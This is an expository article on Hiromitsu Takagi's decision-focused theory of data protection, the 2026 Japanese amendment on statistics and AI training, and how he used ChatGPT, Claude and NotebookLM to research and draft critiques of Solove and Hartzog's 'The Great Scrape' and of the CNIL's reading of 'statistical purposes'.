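# Hiromitsu Takagi's use and assessment of large language models for legal analysis

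## Who Takagi is, what he argues about data protection, and when he began using AI models

Hiromitsu Takagi is a Japanese computer security researcher who writes on data protection law, the rules on what organisations may do with information about people. He publishes on a personal blog, whose Japanese name means roughly "Hiromitsu Takagi's diary at home", and in the law journal *Jōhō Hōsei Kenkyū*. His series there, "From personal information protection to personal data protection", reached its tenth instalment in 2025. In the abstract of that instalment, *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ⑽*, Takagi (2025) explains that the first half uses legislative history to settle what Japanese law means by "personal information". The second half uses fifty years of Western literature to establish what the law is for and how Japan should revise it. During the latest review of the Japanese law, he sent three opinions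 to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national regulator.

Since about the middle of 2025, Takagi has done much of his research with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he publishes long extracts from the conversations on his blog. He uses the models on material he knows well, and he judges nearly everything they produce by his own definite and rather unusual theory of data protection.

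### Decisions about people, not data as such

The fullest English statements of the theory are two blog posts drafted by language models. ChatGPT wrote the English text of *Digital Omnibus, Scope and Relevance* (Takagi, 2025), and Anthropic's Claude wrote that of *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR* (Takagi, 2026). Because Takagi corrected the drafts over many rounds and published them as his own position, they are good evidence of his views, though poor evidence of how he would word them himself.

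His central claim is that data protection law exists to control decision use: using data about a person to evaluate that person and treat them differently as a result. Credit scoring is the example to which the posts keep returning, so take a lender that scores loan applicants. In the simplest kind of model the score is a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each $x$ is a fact about the applicant, such as income or existing debt, and each $w$ is a number that the lender has computed from the records of past borrowers. (The posts argue in words; the formula only makes the parts easier to see.)

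Computing the weights is the creation stage. It turns thousands of individual records into a few numbers about borrowers in general, and nobody gets or loses a loan because of it. Scoring a particular applicant is the application stage, when someone can be wronged.

At the application stage, Takagi relies on the relevance principle, which requires data used to decide about a person to be relevant to the purpose of the decision. He finds it in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". An applicant's income and debts meet this standard, but a taste for jazz does not. Adequacy can also require more data, since a fuller record of income may save an applicant from an arbitrary refusal, so Takagi dislikes the GDPR's label for the provision, "data minimisation".

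Takagi's principle leaves unclear what makes data relevant to a decision. In his own example, a company that knows its customers' musical tastes moves into lending and discovers that taste correlates with repayment. He treats the use of that correlation as plainly illegitimate. Relevance, which he explains as a "rational link" between the data and the decision, must then require more than predictive value, but he offers no test in the post for what else it requires. Lenders who use machine learning will meet this case constantly, because the method is good at finding unexpected correlations.

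On this theory, consent, limits on purpose and rights of access are means to good decisions. In January 2026 Takagi published a summary by Claude of his November 2024 opinion to the Commission. The summary ranks the protected interests. The core interest is that people are evaluated appropriately and that decisions about them are appropriate. The rights to see, correct or stop the use of one's data serve that core, while secrecy and freedom from unwanted sales approaches are by-products.

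The music example also shows how a purpose limit works. Suppose the company first collected the data for market research, replaced the names with codes, and declared that it could no longer identify anyone. If the law accepts that the data are not "personal" in this company's hands, no purpose limit ever applies to them. When the company starts lending years later and finds a way to link the codes to names, the data are available for its lending decisions. Data moved into a new setting are likely to be irrelevant to the decisions made there, so Takagi wants the law to restrict the movement in advance.

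Takagi's position on AI follows from this argument. European law presumes that processing data for statistical purposes, meaning to produce aggregate results, is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. Takagi traces this reasoning to Recommendation (97) 18, a 1997 Council of Europe text on personal data in statistics. As he reads it, statistics do not harm people as long as nobody uses the input data to make decisions about the individuals who supplied it. In his view, the weights of a neural network differ from the coefficients of a regression only in complexity, so training a model is like computing a statistic, and controls should apply when the model is used. He goes further for chatbots trained on public web text, arguing that such training should not count as processing personal data at all because it never builds a systematic file on anyone.

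Professor Sogabe, one of the Japanese specialists who have raised objections, commented in 2023 that trained parameters may be used to evaluate individuals, whereas statistics are not necessarily used that way. Takagi replies, in his own Japanese this time, that people use averages to evaluate individuals every day. Evaluating someone with an average or a model also requires data about that person, and the law can regulate the use of that data. This seems right, since in the formula $w$ cannot produce a decision without $x$. But the reply assumes that $w$ contains no information about any individual past borrower, and Takagi treats leaks and re-identification as separate security risks with their own safeguards.

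At a 2025 roundtable, a lawyer named Kuroda objected that counting can itself do harm. He cited work on a Danish database of circumcisions, which might deter people from a religious practice. Takagi answers that publishing a contentious statistic is free expression. He adds that data protection rules could not prevent it, since enough willing participants would produce the same figure. With some irritation, he says he has been writing for four years that data protection law is about decisions, and wonders whether anybody at the roundtable had read his work.

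### The Japanese bill

The dispute matters in Japan because the government wants to add a version of the statistics argument to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which comes up for review every three years. Under the present Act a business needs consent, with few exceptions, to acquire sensitive information such as a medical history, a creed or a criminal record, even when the information is already public. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026) explain in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, a law firm's newsletter, that a crawl of billions of web pages picks up illness diaries and crime reports, and no AI developer can ask everyone in them for consent. In June 2023 the Commission cautioned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and told it to take steps to keep sensitive information out of the data it collected, and to delete or de-identify any it found before building training sets.

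On 7 April 2026 the cabinet approved an amending bill that introduces a category of "statistics creation etc." This covers analysis that extracts and compares elements of a large body of information to describe its tendencies or properties. The result must not be information about individuals, and the Commission is to specify by rule which kinds of analysis carry little risk. For such analysis, a business could collect public sensitive information without consent if it publishes its name and a description of the work. It could also obtain personal data from another business without consent if statistics are the only purpose, both businesses publish the arrangement, and they record it in a written agreement. The business must then keep to the published purpose and generally may not pass the data on. If it breaks either rule, it risks a surcharge based on its gains.

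The draft closely resembles Takagi's scheme, though this does not show that his opinions shaped it. Watanabe and colleagues think that the initial training of a language model probably qualifies, while tuning a model to one person's tastes or history may not. They are more cautious than Takagi about the trained model itself. They write that a developer cannot assume it is free to license a trained model to others, because source data may remain in the model or be recoverable from it, which is rarely a problem with a published average.

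Takagi points out in a footnote that Japan's current APPI contains no express relevance requirement. He thinks Article 19, which bans improper use, can partly fill this gap. But his case for relaxing control of the creation stage relies on firm control of the application stage, so if the amended Act leaves the gap open, his critics will have a better argument in Japan than in Europe.

The newsletter dates from 6 May 2026, when the text was still a bill and the Commission had yet to issue rules on practical matters such as how precisely a developer must describe its training.

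### How the models came into his work

Takagi uses ChatGPT, Claude and Google's NotebookLM. He uses ChatGPT mainly for research, and its memory function carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. He stores his own writings in Claude as "project knowledge", which the model can use in every conversation within a project. NotebookLM answers questions about sources the user supplies and turns those sources into audio discussions and slides.

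The earliest use of AI models that Takagi himself dates was in mid-2025. On 6 December 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT had been his main research tool for the past six months, and that its research had become notably good since GPT-5 appeared in August. It is less clear when he began using Claude. On 28 January 2026 he introduced an assessment by Claude with the words "as usual", so he was already in the habit of using it, but he did not say for how long. In the December post he mentions that he first had Claude write the new piece "as a continuation of last time", which may mean that Claude also had a part in his post of 20 November, or only that the two posts had the same subject.

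The December post is the first for which Takagi documents his process at length. He wrote it in response to the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission presented on 19 November 2025 to streamline the EU's digital rules. The package includes changes on personal data and on sensitive data in AI training (Caramitti and da Empoli, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). The privacy organisation noyb attacked it for narrowing the definition of personal data. Takagi argues that both sides are fighting over how much data the law covers and neglecting the decisions it was meant to control. He too opposes the narrower definition, because of cases like the music data. He also rejects a special exemption for AI, which he considers unnecessary for training and harmful once it covers decisions.

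Takagi would have preferred to publish this as an academic article with full citations, and had begun one, but European politics was moving too fast. He had also emailed the November post to an eminent German professor, who replied with praise and told Takagi to carry on the work himself because the professor was too old.

Takagi first used Claude to write a draft based on his published papers, but dropped it because it would not persuade European readers and did not reflect the proposal accurately. He then started over with ChatGPT 5.1 by giving it noyb's report. ChatGPT offered to sort the report's points by how useful they were to his position, and at first marked the ones he could agree with. He wanted it to mark the points noyb got wrong instead, and he was pleased with the second sorting. He found that ChatGPT's memory already contained his views, apart from a few missing elements.

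Takagi noticed that Claude's draft covered only the direct control of decisions and left out the preventive role of purpose limits, which became half of the final argument. He gave the rejected draft to ChatGPT to fill this gap, and then had to remove a reference to that unpublished draft as "my previous paper". He also had to explain that relevance applies when someone makes a decision about a person, not to the data used to train a model. When ChatGPT suggested that stronger rules on fully automated decisions might be desirable, he changed the passage to say that the relevance principle already covers every decision that uses personal data, automated or not.

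In the post, Takagi maintains that European lawmakers never meant "processing of personal data" to cover any handling of any information, even though they dropped the older word "file" in the early 1990s. He told ChatGPT that the evidence was in his Japanese articles and that it might be best simply to assert the point, though he expected critics to dismiss it as contrary to the case law. This affects how far to trust the post, because English readers get a contested historical claim without sources. Takagi chose to omit them, so their absence is not a model's error.

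In the published record of his conversation with ChatGPT, Takagi prints many of his own prompts at length but cuts most of the replies to a line or two. Readers can follow what he asked for and objected to, but can seldom check how good the intermediate drafts were. After the English text was finished, he had Claude translate it into Japanese.

Models also played a large part in three later posts. On 28 January 2026 Takagi published Claude's criticism of "The Great Scrape", an American law review article on the mass collection of web data. Three days later he used NotebookLM to turn that post into narrated videos in English and Japanese. On 11 February he published the critique of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which he had researched with GPT-5.2 and drafted with Claude; in March it was still the newest entry on the blog. He published both critiques because of the Japanese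 bill. He expected the bill's opponents to rally behind the American article, and he feared that the CNIL's reading of "statistical purposes" could endanger the EU's finding that Japanese law protects data adequately. That finding lets personal data flow freely from Europe to Japan.

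## Having Claude criticise a law review article

Takagi expected opponents of the Japanese bill to cite *The Great Scrape* (2025), an article by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, American professors who specialise in privacy law. Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping personal data, which means automatically extracting large amounts of it from websites, conflicts with nearly all the principles behind privacy law. But they think a total ban would be a mistake, and want the law to allow scraping where it serves the public interest.

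### What Solove and Hartzog argue

The Fair Information Practice Principles come from a 1973 American government report, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expanded them in its 1980 privacy guidelines. Solove and Hartzog examine eight of the principles and find that scraping breaks each one. Scrapers do not tell people that they are copying their data or ask for consent. They collect it for unspecified purposes, keep it without limit, and sign no contract with the sites they take it from. A right to deletion is also of little use to people who do not know who holds copies of their data.

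Scrapers usually answer that the data are already public. The article argues that people who post something for one audience do not expect a stranger to compile it for another. It cites a US Supreme Court decision that recognised a privacy interest in the FBI's compilations of criminal records, although a diligent reporter could have found the same facts in public records at courthouses and police stations.

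Even so, they oppose a ban, because search engines, journalists and researchers depend on scraping, and because a ban would favour big platforms, which could train AI on their own users' data while smaller rivals had none. They do not want to rely on consent either, because people click "accept" without understanding what they are agreeing to, and websites would then sell the data in private deals.

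Under their proposal, a scraper must first show that the collection is necessary for the public interest. Four principles would guide the law. The risk of harm must be reasonable. The benefits to society must outweigh the risks and at least match the scraper's own gain. The decision process must be open and representative, and scraped data should normally keep the protections of other personal data. A company may profit from scraping, but workplace efficiency or smoother shopping would not justify it. They admit that such a framework will be difficult to create.

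They differ most from Takagi in arguing that the law can often intervene best at the moment of scraping, because later uses are harder to control.

### Three disappointing audio discussions

Takagi read the article after someone mentioned it at an academic meeting in December 2025. By late January he no longer heard anyone objecting to the plan to let AI developers collect public sensitive information without consent. He expected the press and the Japan Federation of Bar Associations to start objecting once a bill reached parliament, and thought they might rally around this article. The government promulgated the resulting law on 17 July 2026, as Masayuki Watanabe (2026) reports in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*. The title of Takagi's post asks, roughly, whether people are still relying on the likes of Solove.

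His first complaint was that the article lumps ChatGPT together with Clearview AI, a company that scraped more than three billion images to build a face recognition system that police forces used. He thought people would have to read the article to see how bad it was, and that few would. He then found a TeachPrivacy video, *Is Online Scraping Legal?*, in which the authors discuss their argument. It had 235 views on YouTube, and he doubted that anyone but specialists would watch it.

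So he gave the video to NotebookLM and had it generate audio discussions in Japanese. He first asked for a critical explanation. He offers the resulting 18-minute discussion to his readers as an outline, but found hardly any criticism in it beyond the point that "public interest" lacks a standard. He then gave NotebookLM his three opinions to the Commission as well, and asked it to criticise the authors in light of them. It introduced both positions without arguing the points on which they differ. Finally he tried the debate mode, with the authors on one side and his opinions on the other. He could not see a conclusion in the result and thought it superficial.

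All three discussions drew on the video rather than the article, which may account for some of their thinness.

### Claude's turn

Takagi next used Claude Opus 4.5, with the same three opinions stored as project knowledge. The opinions date from June 2024, November 2024 and February 2025. In slides for a government panel, Takagi describes the first opinion as a complaint that Japanese law over-regulates data use and generative AI, and the second as the theoretical groundwork.

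Takagi gave Claude the article's web address and asked it only to analyse the contents. Claude noticed that the page was cut off, fetched more, and wrote a summary that left out the four guiding principles. It then offered to explain how the article related to Takagi's opinions, and he told it to go ahead. Claude was therefore the one to suggest assessing the article against his theory, though he had put the theory where Claude would find it.

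Most of the eight criticisms that followed apply the same objection, that the article treats the eight principles as equals. In Takagi's ranking, consent and limits on transfer are only means, so breaching them does no harm in itself where nobody will use the data to make decisions about anyone. Claude used this argument to distinguish Clearview's database, which was built to identify individuals, from the training of a language model.

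Claude also attacked the article's proposal to treat scraping as surveillance. The article uses the scholar David Lyon's definition of surveillance as attention to personal details for purposes such as influence or management. Claude answered that someone who collects data for statistics or training need not have any such purpose towards the individuals concerned. It also rejected the idea that copying a page its owner deliberately published can be a security breach, an objection that has force even if one rejects Takagi's theory. Claude preferred Takagi's question, whether anyone uses the data to make a decision about a person, to the vaguer question of public interest. Takagi's question is easier to answer when the data is collected, but it too becomes vague once someone makes a decision, because he does not define relevance.

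Takagi then asked whether Claude could use his opinions to explain why the principles exist, and offered to add papers if the opinions were not enough. Claude made an outline and listed what it lacked: the details of the OECD negotiations, the history of each principle, the origin of the European concept of "processing", and the different senses of "fairness". It picked out the journal articles likely to help from a note in one of the opinions, and named a page range. Takagi uploaded condensed versions of parts 9 and 10 of his series, then of parts 6 to 8. He does not say how he condensed them.

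The papers improved Claude's argument. Parts 9 and 10 define deciding about individuals as systematically sorting a set of people into groups by their data and treating the groups differently. Disclosing a single record once falls outside this definition. Claude also took evidence from parts 6 to 8 that lawmakers had meant "processing" more narrowly than "handling". Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984, for example, defined it as performing operations "by reference to the data subject". Two German commentators, Dammann and Simitis, wrote in 1997 that recording and replaying video is not automated processing of personal data unless the system can tell different people's data apart and act on the difference. Clearview's system does that, while a crawler copies pages regardless of who appears in them. Claude had asserted this distinction without support in the first round and could now cite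 a legal authority for it.

A conversation from the previous year suggests how much the supplied documents mattered. On 1 March 2025 Takagi asked the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attack a Japanese bill on promoting AI. Takagi (2025) records in *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる* that he gave it no hints and told it to rely on its background knowledge. Claude faulted the bill for lacking data minimisation, purpose limits, impact assessments and privacy by design. In January 2026 Claude condemned Solove and Hartzog for using much the same kind of checklist. The comparison is loose because both the model and the text under review had changed, but Takagi's documents are the most likely reason for the difference.

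### What the authors might reply

When Takagi asked how the authors would respond, Claude predicted six objections and answered them all.

The most basic objection is that collection itself does harm, because people suffer from being watched whatever happens to the data. Claude replied that libraries, newspaper archives and historians would then all be violating privacy. This reply is weak against these authors, who suggest exemptions for journalism and scholarship. A related objection is that the law should act early as a precaution, because nobody can undo a leak. Claude asked what the precaution is supposed to prevent, and gave Takagi's answer, which is bad decisions.

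Claude also expected the authors to warn that companies will use training data for other purposes. It replied that Takagi wants the law to forbid using such data to make decisions about people, stop the holder from passing it on, and require security. That is a fair account of his position, but it does not address the authors' practical worry that people often don't know who has scraped their data.

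Another objection is that language models, unlike statistics, can memorise facts about a person and repeat them. Claude quoted Takagi's opinion that a model spreads the meaning of sentences across a space of many dimensions rather than recording them verbatim. It placed responsibility on users who prompt for personal information and on developers who do not suppress it. But information can be spread out and still be recoverable, so this reply needed technical evidence, which Claude did not offer.

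The authors might also say that protection should grow with technology, whatever lawmakers intended decades ago. Claude answered that they must first name the interest they want to protect.

The remaining objection, a historical one, is that the OECD guidelines are deliberately vague and the American reading of them is as legitimate as the European one. Claude answered that the US Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to keep only relevant and necessary information about people, and that an American delegate to the OECD talks said the need for protection comes from the purpose and use of information rather than its nature. Claude later left this objection out of its English summary, which includes the other five. The omission is unfortunate because Takagi's case depends heavily on what the early texts meant, and a well-read opponent would probably start there.

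### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Takagi also gave Claude the subtitles of Solove and Hartzog's video and asked whether they contained anything new. One passage it picked out was about the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 American law on the reports that lenders, employers and insurers use to judge people. In the article, Solove and Hartzog mention the Act only as a law that does not exclude publicly available information. In the video, Solove ends by praising its "use-based approach". He says the Act applies only to those who use data for background checks or credit reporting, and he sees "some wisdom" in that approach that Americans could revisit.

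Claude called this an extremely important self-contradiction. Lending and hiring are decisions about individuals, so the Act regulates what Takagi calls decision use. Claude argued that if that is wise, the problem cannot be scraping itself.

Takagi remembered that the article mentions the Act only briefly, and asked how it had come up in the video. Claude explained that Solove had used it as a closing example, to show that the authors' proposal had an American precedent. This context weakens the charge, which Claude nevertheless repeated. The authors say that scraping clashes with existing principles, and they propose to allow or forbid it according to its purpose. Praise for a law that regulates how data is used is consistent with that proposal, but harder to reconcile with their view that the law should often intervene when the data is scraped.

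Takagi then told Claude about the Act's origins. The bill of 1969, he wrote, would have required the data to be relevant, but industry objected, and after a political compromise the idea survived only in the clause stating the Act's purpose. In his account, the idea returned in two later American reports, the 1973 report behind the fair information principles and the 1977 report of the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which became the foundation of European data protection law and the OECD guidelines. He added that neither the 1973 report nor the guidelines required anyone to minimise data. The Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 and the EU's 1995 directive used the phrase "not excessive", and the label "data minimisation" first appeared in the GDPR.

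Takagi's history of the Act was in an unpublished sequel to his articles, so Claude could not have found it in the papers he had supplied. Claude accepted it at once and changed its reading of Solove's remark. It had first placed the Act's wisdom in regulating use, but now placed it in the relevance requirement that Congress had failed to enact. The English summary contains both readings. They are compatible, since a law can have the right aim and achieve it only partly, but Claude does not explain this. Claude also writes that Solove omitted the history "apparently because he does not know", although Takagi had said only that the authors were probably not looking at it. Until Takagi publishes the sequel, readers have to take his word for the history of the 1969 bill.

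### "Fully automatic"

In the post's title, Takagi calls the result a "fully automatic" critique by generative AI. This is a fair description of the writing, since Claude composed the criticism and the English summary, and most of Takagi's twelve prompts are only a line or two long. Three days later he used the phrase again, adding in brackets that it was somewhat misleading.

He does not explain the reservation, but the conversation suggests why he had it. Claude took its standard of judgement from his opinions and its best historical evidence from his papers. He told it about the 1969 bill himself and decided which points to pursue. He wrote under the finished summary that he must hurry up and get the paper done, so he evidently did not think the summary could replace the paper.

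In the later post, of 31 January, Takagi describes how he turned the critique into videos. He gave the blog post to NotebookLM, which produced a good English audio discussion at the first attempt. He then added that audio as a source and asked for slides to accompany it, which came out in roughly the order he wanted. Claude converted the slides to PowerPoint. Takagi played the audio while recording the slideshow and turned the pages by hand, which he describes as the only human labour in the process.

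NotebookLM did not produce a good Japanese discussion from the post directly, so Takagi gave it the English audio and asked for a Japanese version with the same content as far as possible. He was surprised that the result kept the liveliness of the original and sounded like a Japanese conversation, and he called it amazing. He found the quality of NotebookLM's own video function disappointing.

He found almost nothing to correct in the English video. The Japanese one had several oddities, most of which he thought viewers would recognise for themselves, but he considered one slide's claim that consent was mandatory misleading. He replaced it in PowerPoint with a statement that regulation is necessary. The original wording would have misrepresented both sides of the dispute, because Takagi thinks AI training does not need consent, and Solove and Hartzog do not trust consent to control scraping.

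## Researching and drafting a critique of the French regulator with two models

Two weeks after his critique of Solove and Hartzog, Takagi published a critique of the French regulator, the CNIL. The dispute concerns organisations that want to train a model on data they already hold, such as customer records. Under the GDPR, they must normally check that training is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. If the training has a statistical purpose, the law presumes that it is compatible.

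The CNIL does not apply this presumption to machine learning. According to its *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), first published in French that April, a statistical purpose exists only where the processing aims to produce "aggregated data for themselves". An organisation may calculate figures and publish or share them, but it may not aim at "taking subsequent decisions, individual or collective". Developers compute aggregates to train a model, so training does not have a statistical purpose under this definition.

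Takagi replies that nobody produces statistics for their own sake, so if later use disqualified a statistic, none would qualify. Governments plan infrastructure from a census, and insurers set premiums from claims data. A bank can even compare an applicant's income with a published average salary.

This is a strong objection to the CNIL's wording, but the CNIL seems to apply a milder rule in practice. Just before the disputed passage, it makes the presumption depend on not using the processing "to make decisions regarding the data subjects", the people whose data was processed. That is close to the rule Takagi defends. In 2025 the CNIL also advised the Paris transport operator RATP on measuring passenger flows. It accepted some uses as statistical because RATP would produce and use anonymous statistics without directly targeting the travellers it had measured. Claude quoted both passages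 to Takagi during the research, but the finished critique includes neither. The CNIL could cite them to show that it lets people use statistics. They might also have helped Takagi, because they make the exclusion of machine learning look like an exception that needs a reason.

### How the wording changed

Takagi blames Recital 162, part of the GDPR's preamble, for the CNIL's mistake. He compares it with two older texts.

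The Council of Europe's explanatory memorandum to Recommendation (97) 18 distinguishes general decisions, such as laws, scales of assessment and vaccination campaigns, from individual ones, such as those on admission, taxation or benefits. Data collected for statistics may serve only general decisions, and there must be "no connection" between having supplied information and being the subject of an individual decision. The danger, according to the memorandum, is that someone will use the data for other purposes.

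Recital 29 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive contains a similar rule. Member states must provide safeguards that "rule out the use of the data in support of measures or decisions" about a particular individual. Takagi takes "the data" to mean the personal data that went into the statistics.

Recital 162 of the GDPR differs in two ways. It extends the restriction to "this result or the personal data", so it seems to cover the finished statistic as well. It also describes what a statistical purpose "implies" instead of giving instructions to governments.

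Takagi attributes the second change to the type of law. A directive works through national legislation, so it had to list requirements for governments, whereas the GDPR applies directly and has its own article on statistics. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no such recital. The sentence is also missing from a Council document of 20 November 2015, but appears in the compromise text of 15 December. He concludes that the drafters added it late to explain why the law favours statistics. On this reading, the CNIL has mistaken an explanation for a definition, since an explanation can mention features that are sufficient to make statistics harmless without making each of them compulsory.

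The directive is two years older than the Recommendation, which weakens the post's claim that EU law took over the Recommendation as its framework. The memorandum can show how European officials understood the rule in 1997, but it cannot be the source of the directive's wording. The dates also do not show who proposed the sentence, because by December 2015 the Council was negotiating with the European Parliament and the Commission. Takagi suspected that the Council wanted to answer people who asked why statistics deserved special treatment, but ChatGPT searched for evidence of this and found nothing clear.

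The word "implies" is another difficulty, because if a statistical purpose implies that nobody uses the result for individual decisions, then processing meant for such decisions does not have a statistical purpose. Read alone, the sentence favours a strict interpretation. But Recital 162 also contains a better argument for Takagi, which his post leaves out. Just before the disputed sentence, it describes statistical purposes as operations necessary for surveys or for producing statistical results, and adds that those results "may further be used for different purposes", which is hard to reconcile with "for themselves".

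### Research with ChatGPT

Takagi had been planning to answer his Japanese critics in an academic paper. In early February 2026, he was using ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Thinking) to look something up when one of its replies included the CNIL's guidance. The guidance was the last of four items in the reply and the only one that alarmed him.

Takagi gave ChatGPT a post from April 2025 in which he had set out the 1997 memorandum and noticed something odd about Recital 162. He had meant to check later how the recital came about. Now he wanted to know whether the CNIL had read it literally or whether someone had deliberately introduced a stricter idea during drafting. ChatGPT proposed comparing successive drafts, and he agreed.

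Takagi also asked for a careful linguistic analysis of the French. ChatGPT pointed out that, grammatically, the CNIL's sentence requires that the processing not aim at decisions, and does not directly forbid using statistical results for them. Takagi concluded that the sentence alone could still mean what the Council of Europe had meant, and that only the rest of the guidance ruled out that reading. He then brought up the published average himself, and ChatGPT agreed that the CNIL's definition failed in that case.

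The search for supporters and critics produced little. ChatGPT reported that the CNIL had taken the same position in a 2023 opinion on official statistics, and that other writers mostly quoted or summarised it. Takagi remembered that the legal commentaries he had consulted did little more than refer readers to the 1997 Recommendation.

The most interesting find was a 2022 submission to the CNIL on smart cameras from PERIFEM, a trade association for French retailers and shopping centres. According to ChatGPT, PERIFEM argued that its members could act on anonymous statistics as long as the effect was on a group rather than a particular person. This may be why the CNIL later wrote "individual or collective". Claude also suggested that the CNIL wanted to close a loophole, but did not mention PERIFEM.

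Takagi thought the CNIL had more likely borrowed from academic work on group privacy, which deals with group harms that individual rights do not address. He admitted that he did not yet understand the different schools and had ChatGPT summarise them. The published critique gives group privacy as the likely motive, without evidence, and does not mention PERIFEM.

Takagi answers the worry about groups by arguing that a decision about a group is a set of decisions about individuals, because nobody can carry it out without identifying who belongs to the group. This answer does not depend on the motive. If an insurer charges more in one postcode, it makes a decision about each policyholder based on their address. The legal test should then be whether the address is relevant to the premium. Takagi had this idea before it appeared in either model's output.

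### Drafting with Claude

Takagi pasted the ChatGPT conversation into Claude and asked for a summary "in Claude's own way". He then had Claude check the guidance in French and English, along with the advice to RATP.

Takagi devised the step-by-step argument at the centre of the critique. It begins with the most charitable reading, that the CNIL has merely copied Recital 162. The phrase "for themselves" is not in the recital, but could be a loose paraphrase. That reading fails when the CNIL uses the phrase as a test to exclude machine learning. Takagi had wondered whether the machine learning passage could serve as the last step, and Claude worked out why it could. Takagi then added that the strict reading protects nobody, since a developer can train the same model on another legal ground.

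Claude's outline started with the background law. Takagi thought readers would not see what the problem was, so he moved the CNIL's odd claim to the front. The outline then covered the misunderstanding, whether the CNIL really meant the claim, and the forgotten relevance principle as the cause. Takagi told Claude to leave out the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which he considers a separate problem that European scholars often confuse with this one. He also pasted in the English memorandum so that Claude would work from the original rather than his blog.

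Takagi liked the first English draft, especially the opening. He asked Claude to add the example of the average and to say more about the recital's wording. He also had Claude check the text for gaps and ambiguities. He called the result excellent and said two of the points Claude raised had been bothering him too. He cut the list of points from the record, so readers cannot judge the check.

Takagi was still bothered by the draft's claim that the GDPR had turned a requirement into a definition. He thought the GDPR had turned the requirement into an explanation that needed to state only sufficient conditions. Claude called this more accurate than its own version, and ChatGPT said it would make the critique more persuasive. In the replies he prints, neither model mentions the difficulty with "implies".

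ChatGPT reviewed the drafts and listed places that a regulator might attack. Takagi answered that softening the language was a mistake. He wanted to refute the CNIL, not merely avoid having his words picked apart, and to keep the argument simple enough to follow. ChatGPT then offered ways to tighten the argument without weakening it.

Takagi gave Claude the comments, said he did not necessarily agree with them, and asked which were useful. Claude chose three and revised the critique. It specified that "harm" meant harmful decisions, leaving data leaks and re-identification to other rules, and noted that the CNIL wrote "subsequent" decisions, not "immediate" ones. It also reworded a claim about the Council to show what the claim was based on. After a second review, Takagi sorted the comments himself and told Claude to skip one, consider another and add references for the third.

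Claude wrote the French and Japanese versions too. Takagi asked whether the French text took a French point of view and whether it quoted the original documents. Several quotations across the versions needed correcting. He prescribed some terms for the Japanese version and complained that Claude used too many dashes in it and that parts were hard to read or ungrammatical.

In his introduction, Takagi says he had trouble getting a good structure from Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because the argument was more complex than in earlier posts. Opus 4.6 came out while he was working, and when he started again with it, the draft came together easily. He does not publish the failed attempt or mark which version wrote which reply. His remark is a useful first-hand comparison of the two versions on the same job, but he may also have had a clearer plan by the second attempt, so it cannot show how much of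 the improvement came from the model.

### Whom he wanted to reach

Takagi wanted the critique to reach the CNIL, so he made the English and French texts the main versions and had Claude leave Japan out of them. He expresses his fear for the EU's adequacy finding on Japan in his conversation with ChatGPT, where he notes that Japan is about to permit what the CNIL excludes. He cites no EU body that has linked this change to the adequacy finding.

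Takagi explains this concern and Claude's authorship of the text in Japanese, so a French official who reads only the French text will learn of neither. He does not say that he sent the text to the CNIL, and no reply from the CNIL is known.

In Japan, the opposition Takagi expected did come. In a July 2026 newsletter on the parliamentary debate, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe reports that the statistics exception was the main point of dispute. Critics objected that businesses could obtain medical histories, even with names and addresses, without consent. The magazine FACTA (2026) warned in *「個情法」改悪* of a future in which data is used to evaluate people and discriminate against them. Takagi shares this fear, but he would prevent such a future by controlling the decisions made about people.

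### Objections to treating training as statistics

Sogabe drew his distinction between trained parameters and statistics in response to an article's argument that businesses need not declare model training as a purpose. He found the reasoning persuasive, and accepted that a company may use a model to evaluate people who are not in the model's training data. But he thought even an indirect effect might matter if the law exists to prevent disadvantage to individuals.

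The 1997 memorandum partly supports his point. It says that statistical information concerns "mass phenomena" and cannot have individualised consequences, whereas a credit-scoring model is designed to have such consequences. Takagi's best reply is that the memorandum lists "scales of assessment" among general decisions. A tax scale is general even though officials later apply it to each taxpayer, and a scoring model is arguably a complicated scale.

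The critique could make this case better. When a bank compares an applicant with an average, the critique calls this a "general decision", but accepting or refusing one person is plainly an individual decision. A better argument is that the bank does not single out the applicant for having contributed to the average. That argument is harder to make when a bank trains a model on its own customers and then scores the same people.

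While answering Sogabe, Takagi found an awkward example in a 2022 report by the staff of Japan's data protection commission. The staff consider it improper to use pseudonymised personal information as training data with the intention of building an AI system to assist illegal discrimination. Takagi says the report takes the wrong direction and needs correcting, because the discrimination occurs when someone applies the system to a person's data. But it is hard to see why the law should wait until someone has been discriminated against if the company's intention is already clear.

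Besides raising the circumcision database, Kuroda asked whether a table cell containing "1" is still a statistic when it describes one person, and whether "2" is any better. Takagi answers that official statisticians have long handled this with disclosure control, methods that keep small numbers from revealing individuals. Kuroda worried that all the exploratory analysis behind a statistic would be exempt from limits on what data may be used for. Takagi replies that processing data does not in itself harm anyone. Kuroda also doubted the analogy between statistics and AI but, as Takagi notes, gave no reason.

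A language model that has memorised a rare fact about someone and can repeat it resembles a table with a "1" in it. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To be anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data used in training or obtain it through queries. The French regulator, the CNIL, has also consulted developers and users on the status of models, as described in its *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025), and used the answers to prepare guidance.

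Takagi cannot leave this problem entirely to security rules, because Recital 162 also says that the result of statistical processing is not personal data. If someone can extract personal data from a model, the model does not fit that description, whatever its owner uses it for. His answer to Kuroda suggests a solution. Statisticians check their tables before releasing them, and developers could be required to check their models too. The new Japanese law partly provides for this. In a paper of 1 October 2026, the secretariat of the Personal Information Protection Commission describes the exception as covering AI models that no longer correspond to particular individuals. Developers must also take measures such as preventing the original data from being restored.

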